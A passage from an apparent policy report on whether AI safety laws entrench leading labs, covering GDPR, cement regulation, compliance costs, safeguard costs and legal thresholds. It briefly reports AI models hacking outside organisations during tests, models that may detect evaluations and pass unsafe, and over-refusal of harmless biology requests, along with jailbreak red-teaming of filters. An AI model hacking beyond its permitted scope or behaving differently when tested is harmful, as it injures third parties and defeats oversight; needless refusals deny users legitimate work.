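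The study cannot separate these explanations because it has no control group. The GDPR applied to any site aimed at European users, wherever its owner was, and some owners changed their sites for all users. The economists also had only one scan from before the law, and the industry's use of suppliers had grown by 6% over the previous year. They therefore trust their one-week result more than their six-month one. They note that Peukert and others found a similar rise in concentration with different data, collected from the viewpoint of an American visitor.

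### Markets that did not become more concentrated

Advertising was the exception among the four largest types of supplier. The other three, social media tools, hosting and audience measurement, became more concentrated in the first week but ended the year slightly less concentrated than they had started. The concentration index for social media tools, which Facebook led, fell from 4,258 to 4,103.

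The law did not favour bigger suppliers at every level of the market. Google and Facebook extended their lead over other suppliers, but when Johnson and colleagues left those two out, the concentration index for the rest fell by 6% in the first week, meaning their market shares became a little more equal. In "native" advertising, which imitates the articles around it, sites that dropped one of two suppliers kept the market leader, Taboola, only 22% of the time, though there were just 23 such cases.

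Concentration rose most where the legal risk was greatest. In the first week it rose by 19% among suppliers that probably handled personal data and by 6% among those that probably did not. Regulators had also criticised the advertising business more than any other part of the industry. This pattern makes it more likely that the law caused the increase, and suggests that a rule aimed at one dangerous activity will disrupt the rest of an industry much less.

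These results are evidence against the idea that a strict law always entrenches the leading firms, but they are a weak test of safety rules because the GDPR is a privacy law and regulators barely enforced it against this industry in 2018. A stronger test would compare market shares before and after an enforced safety law took effect, both in the market it covered and in a similar market it did not cover. The American research on pollution and compliance staff does not include such a test, so it is still unclear how often a strict safety law leaves competition unharmed.

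### Apps that vanished and apps that never appeared

The GDPR may also have discouraged newcomers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of available apps, 2.8 million at the end of 2017, fell by nearly a third within a year. Launches of new apps fell by 47%.

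The apps that vanished accounted for about 3% of use, so consumers would hardly have missed them. The loss of new apps mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, but it would barely have changed if the law had deterred only hopeless projects. Developers evidently cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that halves the number of attempts also prevents many successes. Using a statistical model of demand, the economists estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, but they did not put a value on the extra privacy.

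A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) offers another explanation for the disappearances. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support a recent version of Android, and in 2018 it began removing those that did not. The number of apps fell by more than 116,000 on one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop in its store. Janßen and colleagues had ruled out Google's policies as the cause because the ones they knew of came much earlier or much later, but they overlooked these removals.

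The economists' own comparison between countries has a similar problem. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU with different cultures or languages, including India and Japan. The economists take this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but Google removing apps worldwide would produce the same pattern.

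Google's housekeeping does not explain the fall in new apps as easily, because arrivals also halved in Apple's store, which it did not affect. But arrivals began to fall in both stores before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as the economists think, or something else may have made apps less attractive to build. In the economists' 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had built. So the law did deter some developers, though the survey does not show that it deterred half of them.

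None of this measures entrenchment directly, because the researchers counted apps and did not calculate the market shares of the companies behind them.

### Cement plants and the Clean Air Act

Cement is more like frontier AI in one respect, because a newcomer has to spend a great deal before it sells anything. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied how the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the main American air-pollution law, affected makers of Portland cement, the kind usually used in concrete. He focused on the sunk cost of entry, the money a newcomer cannot get back if it fails.

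Companies do not publish that cost, so Ryan inferred it from their behaviour. He first estimated how cement firms decide whether to enter a market, expand or close, given the demand and competition they face. He then looked for the costs at which those decisions would maximise a firm's profits over time. If firms stayed out of markets that looked profitable, for example, he would infer that entry was expensive.

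Ryan concluded that the amendments had significantly raised the sunk cost of entry. He estimated that this cost cement buyers and producers together between $810 million and $3.2 billion. The estimate covers only the cement market and does not count the offsetting benefits of cleaner air.

The usual way to estimate the cost of such a rule is to ask engineers what existing plants must spend to comply. Ryan found that this method leaves out the harm to consumers and gets the direction of the effect on established firms wrong. Suppose, for example, that a region has two cement plants that each earn $10 million a year, and a third company is about to build one for $60 million. Competition from the new plant would reduce every plant's profit to $7 million a year. Then a pollution rule adds $1 million a year to each plant's costs and raises the price of building a new one to $90 million, so the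 third company gives up. The two existing plants each earn $9 million a year under the rule, compared with the $7 million they would have earned without it.

| | Plants | Yearly profit of each established plant |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | $10 million |
| Later, without the rule | 3 | $7 million |
| Later, with the rule | 2 | $9 million |

Without the rule, the third plant would have opened, so the rule's effect is the difference between the second row and the last. The rule leaves each established plant $2 million better off, and their customers keep paying the higher prices of a market with two suppliers. The engineers report that the rule costs each established plant $1 million a year because they compare the first row with the last.

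Ryan's estimates depend on his model, which assumes that cement firms plan ahead rationally and that the amendments, rather than some other change in the same years, made entry more expensive. His point about accounting holds even if those assumptions are wrong. An AI company may sincerely complain about the cost of a safety rule and still gain overall if the rule also keeps a competitor out.

### Compliance staff in American firms

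*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) examines which firms carry most of the burden of regulation as a whole. It combines records of the jobs at individual American workplaces with descriptions of each job's tasks to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill pays for compliance work. The average share was between 1.3% and 3.3% from 2002 to 2014, and the total came to $239 billion in 2014.

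Mid-sized firms bore the heaviest compliance burden. In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang report that firms with around 500 employees spent a share of wages on compliance about 47% greater than the smallest firms did. That share was also 18% greater than large firms' share, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. Together, these figures imply that large firms spent a share about 25% greater than the smallest firms did, the reverse of what people usually assume.

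The paper gives three possible reasons: fixed costs, rules that become stricter as firms grow, and uneven enforcement. Small firms escape many rules, while large firms spread the fixed costs of compliance over a big payroll. Mid-sized firms have outgrown the exemptions but are not yet big enough to absorb the cost easily.

The measure leaves out work that firms send to outside lawyers and accountants. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the authors cite industry surveys in which such work makes up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. Small firms may well outsource more than that, in which case the study understates their burden. The measure also leaves out businesses that never opened because compliance would have cost too much, since they have no payroll.

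A second-tier AI developer, such as the well-funded challenger that Provos worries about, is in much the same position as the middle group. However, the amounts in the American data are small. Suppose such a developer spends $400 million of its $2 billion budget on wages, and large firms' compliance costs equal 2% of their wages. A burden 18% heavier than theirs would cost the developer an extra $1.4 million a year, less than 0.1% of its budget. This difference would affect who could compete only if AI safety rules were far more expensive than ordinary American regulation.

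### The $10,585 figure

People who argue that regulation crushes small firms often cite a much larger number from *The Impact of Federal Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (2010), which the economists Nicole Crain and Mark Crain wrote for the Small Business Administration. They estimated that federal regulation cost $10,585 per employee each year in firms with fewer than 20 employees, 36% more than in firms with 500 or more.

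According to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations*, the per-employee figures come from an estimated national total of $1.75 trillion a year, the sum of four kinds of cost. More than 70% of that total rests on an index of how good people think a country's regulation is. The Crains estimated how much a worse score reduces national income and counted the loss as a cost of regulation. Most of the $1.75 trillion is therefore a statistical estimate of lost national income, which would not appear in any firm's accounts.

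The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Congressional Research Service Report Finds Major Trouble in SBA's Regulatory Costs* publicised that weakness. The center campaigns for stronger regulation, but the head of the White House office that reviews regulations also criticised the study, calling it "deeply flawed" and an "urban legend", as the center recounts in *The SBA's Office of Advocacy Criticism of Its 'Crain and Crain' Report*. Shapiro (2011), the center's vice-president, pointed out in a letter to the agency that one of the two reviewers before publication had written little more than "I looked it over and it's terrific". The agency's own advocacy office later said that people had presented "certain theoretical estimates" as verifiable facts.

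The critics have a strong case against the total, but the comparison between small and large firms is a separate matter. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2010) published the breakdown:

| Yearly cost per employee | Fewer than 20 employees | 20 to 499 | 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic regulation | $4,120 | $4,750 | $5,835 |
| Environmental rules | $4,101 | $1,294 | $883 |
| Tax paperwork | $1,584 | $760 | $517 |
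| Workplace safety and homeland security | $781 | $650 | $520 |
| All federal regulation | $10,585 | $7,454 | $7,755 |

The first row, where small firms pay less than large ones, is based on the disputed index. Without that row, small firms would pay $6,466 per employee and large firms $1,920, so small firms would pay more than three times as much instead of 36% more. Most of that gap comes from environmental rules. The claim that small firms bear more therefore depends mainly on how the Crains divided environmental costs among firms of different sizes, and the criticism of the index does not show whether they did that well. In workplace safety, the category nearest to AI safeguards, the difference is only $261 a year per employee.

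The Crains also found that mid-sized firms have the lowest costs, whereas Trebbi and colleagues found that they have the highest. The two findings are not directly comparable, because a firm with 500 employees is on the border between the Crains' middle and large groups. The payroll study by Trebbi and colleagues is the better guide to which firms have the highest costs, because it is based on the jobs people actually do.

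### What carries over to AI

The app results probably exaggerate the effect a safety law would have at the frontier of AI. One or two people can write an app, so the price of legal advice may determine whether they do. A cost that would stop an app developer would be tiny compared with a frontier developer's computing bill. The app results are more relevant to small companies that adapt open-weight models, if a law were broad enough to cover them.

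Cement is the closest match because entry is expensive and the damage comes from new plants not being built. But each new cement plant needs its own physical pollution equipment, while an AI developer can cheaply copy a published test or filter, which weakens one of the five conditions for a moat. A secure data centre is more like the pollution equipment, so Ryan's finding would be a more serious warning if safeguards of that kind made up most of the cost.

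Customers could also shield large labs from competition, regardless of compliance costs, as the websites did for Google when they stayed with it. A hospital choosing between two AI models might pick the famous supplier because the hospital's lawyers felt safer, or because it feared that a regulator would take the lesser-known model off the market. An official list of the models that met the requirement could counter this by giving an unknown company the same approval as a famous one.

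Time also matters more in AI than in cement. The rise in concentration among website suppliers had largely disappeared after six months, which is a short time in the cement business. But Mozilla estimates that the best closed models lead open ones by only about four months, so even a temporary advantage could last longer than the lead it protects.

Legislatures wrote the GDPR and the Clean Air Act amendments, so an incumbent could not make those laws stricter just by improving its own conduct, as a leading AI lab could if every developer had to match the strongest safeguards. The record from websites, apps and cement therefore offers no evidence on how leading labs would use that power to tighten the rules.

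## What do the strongest safeguards cost to build and run?

Whether a leading-practice requirement would shut challengers out depends on how much they would have to spend on safeguards and whether that spending would grow with their size. Developers publish little about either. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus for investors, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The best figures come from research papers, press statements and company accounts, and most cover only part of a safeguard's cost.

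### Misuse filters

The most detailed figures for a filter date from early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two extra AI models that Anthropic ran alongside Claude. One reads what the user types. The other scores Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway, so users do not have to wait for a check at the end. The team trained both filters on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

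The filters raised the computing needed to answer users, and therefore its cost, by 23.7%. This version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, Claude refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it when the filters were running, compared with 14% without them.

Because this cost rises with every answer, it makes up about the same share of running costs for large and small developers. But a challenger that competes on price could still see its costs rise by a larger percentage. Suppose a leader's model costs $10 to do a given amount of work, and its filter adds $2.37. If a challenger's model does the same work for $2, an identical filter would more than double its costs. The challenger might be able to use a smaller filter if the law judged filters by how well they worked.

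The 23.7% figure is also nearly two years old. Sharma and colleagues noted that their examples could train other kinds of filter, such as linear probes. A probe reads signals inside the model already running, so it needs far less computing than a second model. A legislator who relied on the 2025 figure would probably overestimate what a newcomer must pay today.

Filters also lose a developer some goodwill by refusing harmless requests. On ordinary Claude traffic, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 extra refusals per 10,000 requests. Few customers would notice that, but most never ask about chemistry, so the average probably understates the effect on those who do.

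Wrongful refusals may affect biologists much more. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of software that screens biological designs for danger, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. These figures do not separate the effects of outside filters from those of the models' own training. Sonnet refused far more harmless sequences than Opus but only slightly more toxin sequences (83% against 76%). A start-up that sells to vaccine laboratories would lose far more business from refusals like Sonnet's than a general chatbot company would, whatever their sizes.

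The 2025 figures also complicate any proposal to require the strongest filter. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early prototype, which held up well but refused far more requests than later versions. The 0.38-point figure belongs to an improved version, which the team tested mainly with automated attacks. A regulator who required both the prototype's proven strength and the later version's lower refusal rate would be combining results from two different systems.

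Sharma and colleagues don't give the fixed cost of developing the filters. Their paper names more than 40 authors. If 20 people had worked on the project for a year at $500,000 each, it would have cost $10 million, which is 4% of a $250 million annual budget and 0.04% of a $25 billion one. The staffing and the cost per person are guesses, but the total would have to be several times higher to strain a developer with a $2 billion annual budget.

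### Security of the weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of security for model weights, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states. The financial cost of the higher levels is much less clear. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) point out in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that strong security is partly physical. A developer may have to restrict the hardware it uses, guard its data centres and protect key members of staff.

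Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had recently delayed training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article. This is evidence that security can slow a leading company, but it does not show what the company bought.

Secure hardware could be the largest item in a security budget, because its cost would rise with the amount of computing. As a rough comparison, O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate for nuclear plants, where extra quality checks make up 41% of what builders pay for steel and 23% of what they pay for concrete, even though both are ordinary materials.

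Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If secure data centres had cost 5% more than ordinary ones, it would have paid about $450 million extra in those six months. A challenger that spends $400 million a year on computing would pay an extra $20 million a year. Because both would pay the same percentage, this kind of security would make AI more expensive without favouring the larger company.

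Anthropic rents much of its computing. It plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If those suppliers build data centres with stronger security for Anthropic, they can rent similar ones to its rivals. A small customer would have less say over the design and might have to wait for space, but it would not have to build its own. Requiring such data centres might favour the larger company if only the leaders could get them.

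### Testing before release

Labor is the main expense in some safeguard tests. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on nearly every dangerous question. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage records that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. At an assumed $150 an hour, that work would cost about $500,000 to $1.1 million. Anthropic may have paid much less, because it paid for successful attacks rather than by the hour.

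On those assumptions, one such exercise would take less than 0.5% of a $250 million annual budget. A developer would have to repeat it for new filters and new dangers, and ten exercises a year could take more than 4%. That would be a noticeable burden for the smallest developer but trivial for a company with a $2 billion budget.

A developer needs biologists to design and judge tests of whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen. O'Keefe and Frazier think a large firm could manage such evaluations but that they might be prohibitive for a smaller one. They do not estimate the cost. Qualified biologists are scarce, which could matter more than their fees.

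A developer also has to run its tests safely, which has proved harder than the companies expected. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, a specialist testing firm. A configuration error had given the model internet access, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic had just reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A small developer can rent the computing power for a test cheaply, but it also needs someone who can prevent a model skilled at hacking from reaching the internet.

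Anthropic has published a much broader measure, the share of its AI research computing that went to safety. The share was about 6% in a sample week in July 2026, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out itself, it was 12%. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the two figures as a range for safety monitoring, which is narrower than safety research. Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, so the true share for safety may be larger.

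If research took half of Anthropic's computing budget, which is a guess, 6% of that half would have come to about $270 million in the first half of 2026. But much of that work was presumably research into future methods, which a leading-practice requirement would not oblige anyone to copy. The figure therefore reflects what a rich company chose to spend and is a poor estimate of what a challenger would have to spend.

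### The Accenture agreement

The largest published sum is for the embedded evaluators that Amodei called for. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Accenture, a consulting company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years "in building capacity in this area", according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Claude and its safeguards and assess whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

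Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year for each company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, which cites Bloomberg. At that rate it would take in $67.2 billion in a year, and $200 million would be 0.3% of that. It would be 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, which was $35 billion. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, it would be 40%.

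The $200 million is an investment in a new line of work. Accenture has to hire and train evaluators and develop methods, and it intends to serve other AI developers as well, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The first customer's fees would therefore not have to cover the whole investment, and the comparison above does not show that embedded evaluation would shut out all but the largest developers.

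It is also unclear what the money covers. Accenture's press release described the same $1 billion more loosely, as investment "in AI safety", which could include a good deal of work unrelated to evaluators. Neither company has published a contract price or the number of evaluators.

The legal duty might cost much less. Suppose a law required each developer to host ten evaluators and pay $500,000 a year for each. The total of $5 million would be 1% of the $500 million company's revenue and less than 0.01% of Anthropic's. The smaller company would still spend more than 130 times as large a share of its revenue, but it would probably survive. A larger company would also need more evaluators because they would have more to watch, which would narrow the gap.

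Nobody can give a firm price for embedded evaluation yet, because there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. It is also unsettled who should pay. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but would prefer public or pooled funding later, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic is also discussing trials in which nonprofit groups, including METR, would use their own money and the developer would pay no fee.

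A developer would still have to protect its secrets, which the leading companies are finding expensive, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A challenger whose one advantage is an unpublished training method might have more to fear, and may be reluctant to show that method to consultants who also work for Anthropic. Strict confidentiality rules would reduce the risk of a leak, though the challenger would have to trust those rules.

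The agreement partly supports Provos's charge, since Anthropic plans to pay for evaluators with or without a law. But the barrier is probably much smaller than the billion dollars suggests.

### Delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, or later if safety work had not progressed enough by then. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

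Anthropic did not say what the delay cost, but its accounts allow a rough estimate of one part, the cost of any computing capacity left idle. In the first half of 2026, it spent about $344 million a week on computing and infrastructure, and it has to pay for most of its contracted computing whether or not it uses it. If the delay left 10% of its capacity idle for six weeks, it would waste about $207 million, roughly what it invests in embedded evaluation in a year. It could avoid much of that waste by using the machines to serve customers or do safety research.

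The other part of the cost is lost sales. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, so delaying a model delays income. The company held back Mythos, a powerful model, from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches.

Tech Trenches doubts that the November delay was a real sacrifice. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check when training starts. Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it released new versions of its models ten days before the sale. These are fair reasons to distrust the six-week figure as a measure of cost. But a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic postponed something.

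Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss. The company joined a major share index that day, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 had different causes. It stopped some training after it found that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, as Ghaffary reported. On September 28 it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Weak safeguards caused part of this delay. A developer that works on security and testing early may lose some weeks at the start but save more later, so an estimate that counts only the early weeks will overstate the delay that safeguards cause.

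Whether a leader or a follower loses more from a delay depends on who else has to wait. A leader that is three months ahead and waits alone for six weeks loses nearly half its lead, and may also lose customers who pay extra for the best model. A follower that waits alone falls further behind, but it has no lead to lose and perhaps few customers.

If the law makes every developer wait for the same period, the follower is more likely to suffer, because it may have no older model to sell while it waits. A follower with a budget of $2 billion a year would spend about $230 million during a six-week wait before it had any revenue. Its investors would have to provide that money, and they might prefer to back another company. Anthropic, by contrast, had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026.

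Delaying a model's release until a safeguard is ready can again favour the follower. Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release until its misuse filters improve, according to Tech Trenches. By the time a follower builds an equally dangerous model, someone may have solved the filtering problem, so the follower can release its model after a shorter wait. Legislators who want to spare challengers should therefore tie release to a condition that a developer can meet early, rather than to a fixed number of weeks.

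### What followers save

A developer that follows Anthropic can save a good deal on filters because Anthropic published much of its method. Sharma and colleagues explain how they generated their training examples and print the full lists of permitted and forbidden subjects. They also report lessons that took time to learn. They switched from general-purpose models with written instructions to specially trained filters, which can need much less computing, and found that listing the permitted subjects was essential to keeping down wrongful refusals.

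A follower cannot copy everything. The team left out some details to keep the system secure, and the follower still has to train its own filters, find people to attack them and pay for the computing the filters use. If the original project cost $10 million, a follower might do it for perhaps a third or half of that, but its running costs would be no lower than Anthropic's.

Followers may also save on embedded evaluation. Accenture's evaluators can use what they learn about evaluation with later clients, who should then spend less on the evaluators' mistakes. But followers would save little on an experienced security team, and a fixed waiting period would delay the last company as long as the first.

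A requirement to match the leading practice would also limit how much developers save by copying safeguards later. If Anthropic improves its filters every six months, a follower that copies last year's method will spend less, but its filters will be out of date. Followers would benefit most if the law gave them time to catch up after each improvement and required leaders to publish enough for others to copy.

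### Could AI do the compliance work?

Although the legal researchers O'Keefe and Frazier generally take opposite sides on whether AI needs more regulation, both expect AI itself to reduce many of these costs. Companies are building agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. The two researchers argue that if agents keep improving, they will be able to do much of the work that safety rules require more cheaply than people can.

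AI agents could attack models to find weaknesses, run safety tests, defend computer systems and study how a model reaches its decisions. They could also follow changes in the law, draft reports, train employees and answer questions from regulators. Office work of this kind can be expensive. HSBC once estimated that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year on compliance with financial-crime rules, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its American business.

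Some safeguard work is already automated. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and the company's system screened every action before an agent carried it out. The system made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000, Soni reported. Paying people to check that many actions would have been unaffordable. Savings from automation would help challengers most with fixed costs, such as safety reports.

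O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until software can handle most of the compliance work at an acceptable price, so legislators would not have to count on costs falling. Their example is an imagined law against exporting the weights of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to create a pathogen. The law would come into force a month after the government found a tool that could identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, for at most $10,000 per evaluation. The tool would also have to be available to every firm on fair terms.

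The $10,000 cap is a placeholder that legislators could change, so it is not evidence of what testing costs now. The cap is meant to limit the cost for every company, while an exemption for small companies would leave the price unchanged for all others, including Provos's well-funded challenger.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that AI agents cannot guard a data centre and that some tests are designed to use human participants. Software also cannot shorten a waiting period set by law. Automation would therefore help least with physical security and delay, which may be the two largest burdens for a challenger.

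A more serious weakness of the trigger, which they also acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities may arrive before the software that makes compliance cheap. If a model could help an amateur make a pathogen this year but the testing tool wasn't ready until next year, the law would leave the public unprotected until then. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much harm could happen in the gap and how much a costly early rule would hold back new companies.

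Current models perform unevenly on related tasks. In the *BioFirewall* tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every time but missed every toxin, and the only sequence it flagged was harmless. Sonnet and Opus caught more, largely because they refused to process most of the toxins. Screening a sequence is a different task from judging a whole model, and a purpose-built tool might do far better. Still, a tool with a 1% error rate would have to be much more reliable than any of these three models.

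A cheap automated test might also certify a dangerous model as safe if the model can detect that it is being tested. Anthropic warned investors that the possibility of such detection is a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge its models' safety, The Indian Express reported. A regulator would probably want people to check the results for some time, and their wages would keep part of the cost high.

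The companies that the rule might entrench also build the best AI agents. If Claude became the best tool for compliance, Anthropic's rivals might have to buy their safety tests from Anthropic. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest approving tools only when several suppliers offer them, so that no single company can charge what it likes.

### The evidence for each cost

The figures describe different safeguards at different dates, so adding them up would not give the price of a leading-practice requirement.

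| Cost | Best figure | Who reports it | How it behaves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a misuse filter | 23.7% more computing | Sharma and colleagues | Rises with use | From early 2025, and for chemical weapons only |
| Extra refusals, general users | 38 in every 10,000 requests | Sharma and colleagues | Rises with use | An average that hides the effect on scientists |
| Refusals of harmless biology requests | 0% to 37.6%, depending on the model | *BioFirewall* | Rises with use | Mixes filters with the models' own training |
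| Security of weights | A delay of more than a month | Tech Trenches, quoting Anthropic | Partly fixed, partly rises with staff and computing | A length of time, with no sum of money |
| Human attacks on a filter | 405 people and about 4,720 hours | Sharma and colleagues | Fixed for each exercise | No total for what Anthropic paid |
| Embedded evaluators | At least $200 million a year for each of two companies | Anthropic | Largely fixed for a team of a given size | An investment in capacity, and only an expectation |
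| Delayed training | At least six weeks | WPXI, quoting Amodei | Paid in time | Outsiders cannot check the original schedule |
| Automated evaluation | $10,000 per model | O’Keefe and Frazier | Fixed for each evaluation | A ceiling in an imagined law, with no such tool yet on sale |

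## What do AI safety laws cost, and which developers do they reach?

The cost of a safeguard matters only to developers that must adopt it. Most AI safety laws exempt smaller companies through a scope threshold, a level of computing power, revenue or spending above which the rules apply. Lawmakers measure computing power by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The American state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union sets it at 10²⁵, a tenth of that.

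### Where the lines fall

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two tests. A "frontier developer" has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue, so a small lab inside a big company counts as large. Only large frontier developers have the main duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The final New York wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois wording is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

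In June 2026, a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft of the Great American AI Act, with revenue thresholds of $50 million and $500 million. Many observers expect it not to advance, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic proposes covering developers that meet the lower European computing threshold and either of two financial tests.

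| Rule | Computing line | Size test for the main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | In force from January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
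| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵, or designation by the AI Office | None | In force |
| Great American AI Act | Has trained a "frontier model" | Revenue above $500 million, with lighter duties from $50 million | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Proposal |

### Which developers are above them

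Outsiders can't easily tell which developers are covered, because the leading companies seldom publish how much computing they use. CSIS relied on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that the state laws would reach only xAI and OpenAI. But all three models date from 2025, and someone has probably trained a model as large since.

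New York evidently expects its law to cover more companies. In November 2026 it opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Since the three states use the same tests, at least three companies meet them. Google has far more than $500 million in revenue, so it also qualifies if it trained any of its models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same companies would presumably meet the federal draft's upper test.

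The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers more models. Epoch counted about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and all of them fall under the EU's strictest duties regardless of how much their developers earn. Anthropic's proposal starts from the same computing threshold but exempts any developer that falls below both of its financial thresholds. The proposal would certainly cover Anthropic itself.

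Frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have some duties. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, as Gluck points out, although CSIS describes the law as if it applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer could write its report in an afternoon, since it only has to list its website, contact details, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any restrictions. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The civil penalties in the California and New York laws apply only to large frontier developers, so those states can do little to enforce the smaller developers' duties.

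Most AI start-ups fall outside these laws. A company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A start-up that slightly retrains a very large open-weight model is a harder case, because the computing total includes later modifications as well as the original training. But New York and Illinois both define a developer by the computing power it used itself, which suggests the original developer's computing would not count toward the start-up's total.

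### Revenue, spending and computing power

Two invented companies show how much the choice of test matters. Dogwood trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and has not sold anything yet. Elm found a more efficient way to train, so its equally capable model took only 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and it earns $2 billion a year.

| Rule | Dogwood | Elm |
|---|---|---|
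| State laws | Lighter duties only | None |
| EU AI Act | Full duties | Documentation and copyright duties, unless the AI Office designates its model |
| Great American AI Act | None | Full duties, if its model counts as "frontier" |
| Anthropic's proposal | Full duties | None |

A revenue test spares Dogwood even though its model may be as dangerous as any on the market. It may also spare the company for a while after it succeeds, because the state laws use the previous calendar year's revenue. If Dogwood started selling in February and took in $3 billion by December, it would not become a large frontier developer until January.

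A spending test covers Dogwood before it has any customers. Anthropic's version would cover it through the part that counts research spending, and Dogwood is the kind of well-funded challenger that Provos worries about. Whether this is unfair depends on what the threshold is for. Dogwood could afford the invented safeguard from the earlier example, which would cost $50 million plus 1% of its budget, or 4.3% of its $1.5 billion in total. But the money would come from investors who have seen no return, whereas an incumbent would pay out of sales.

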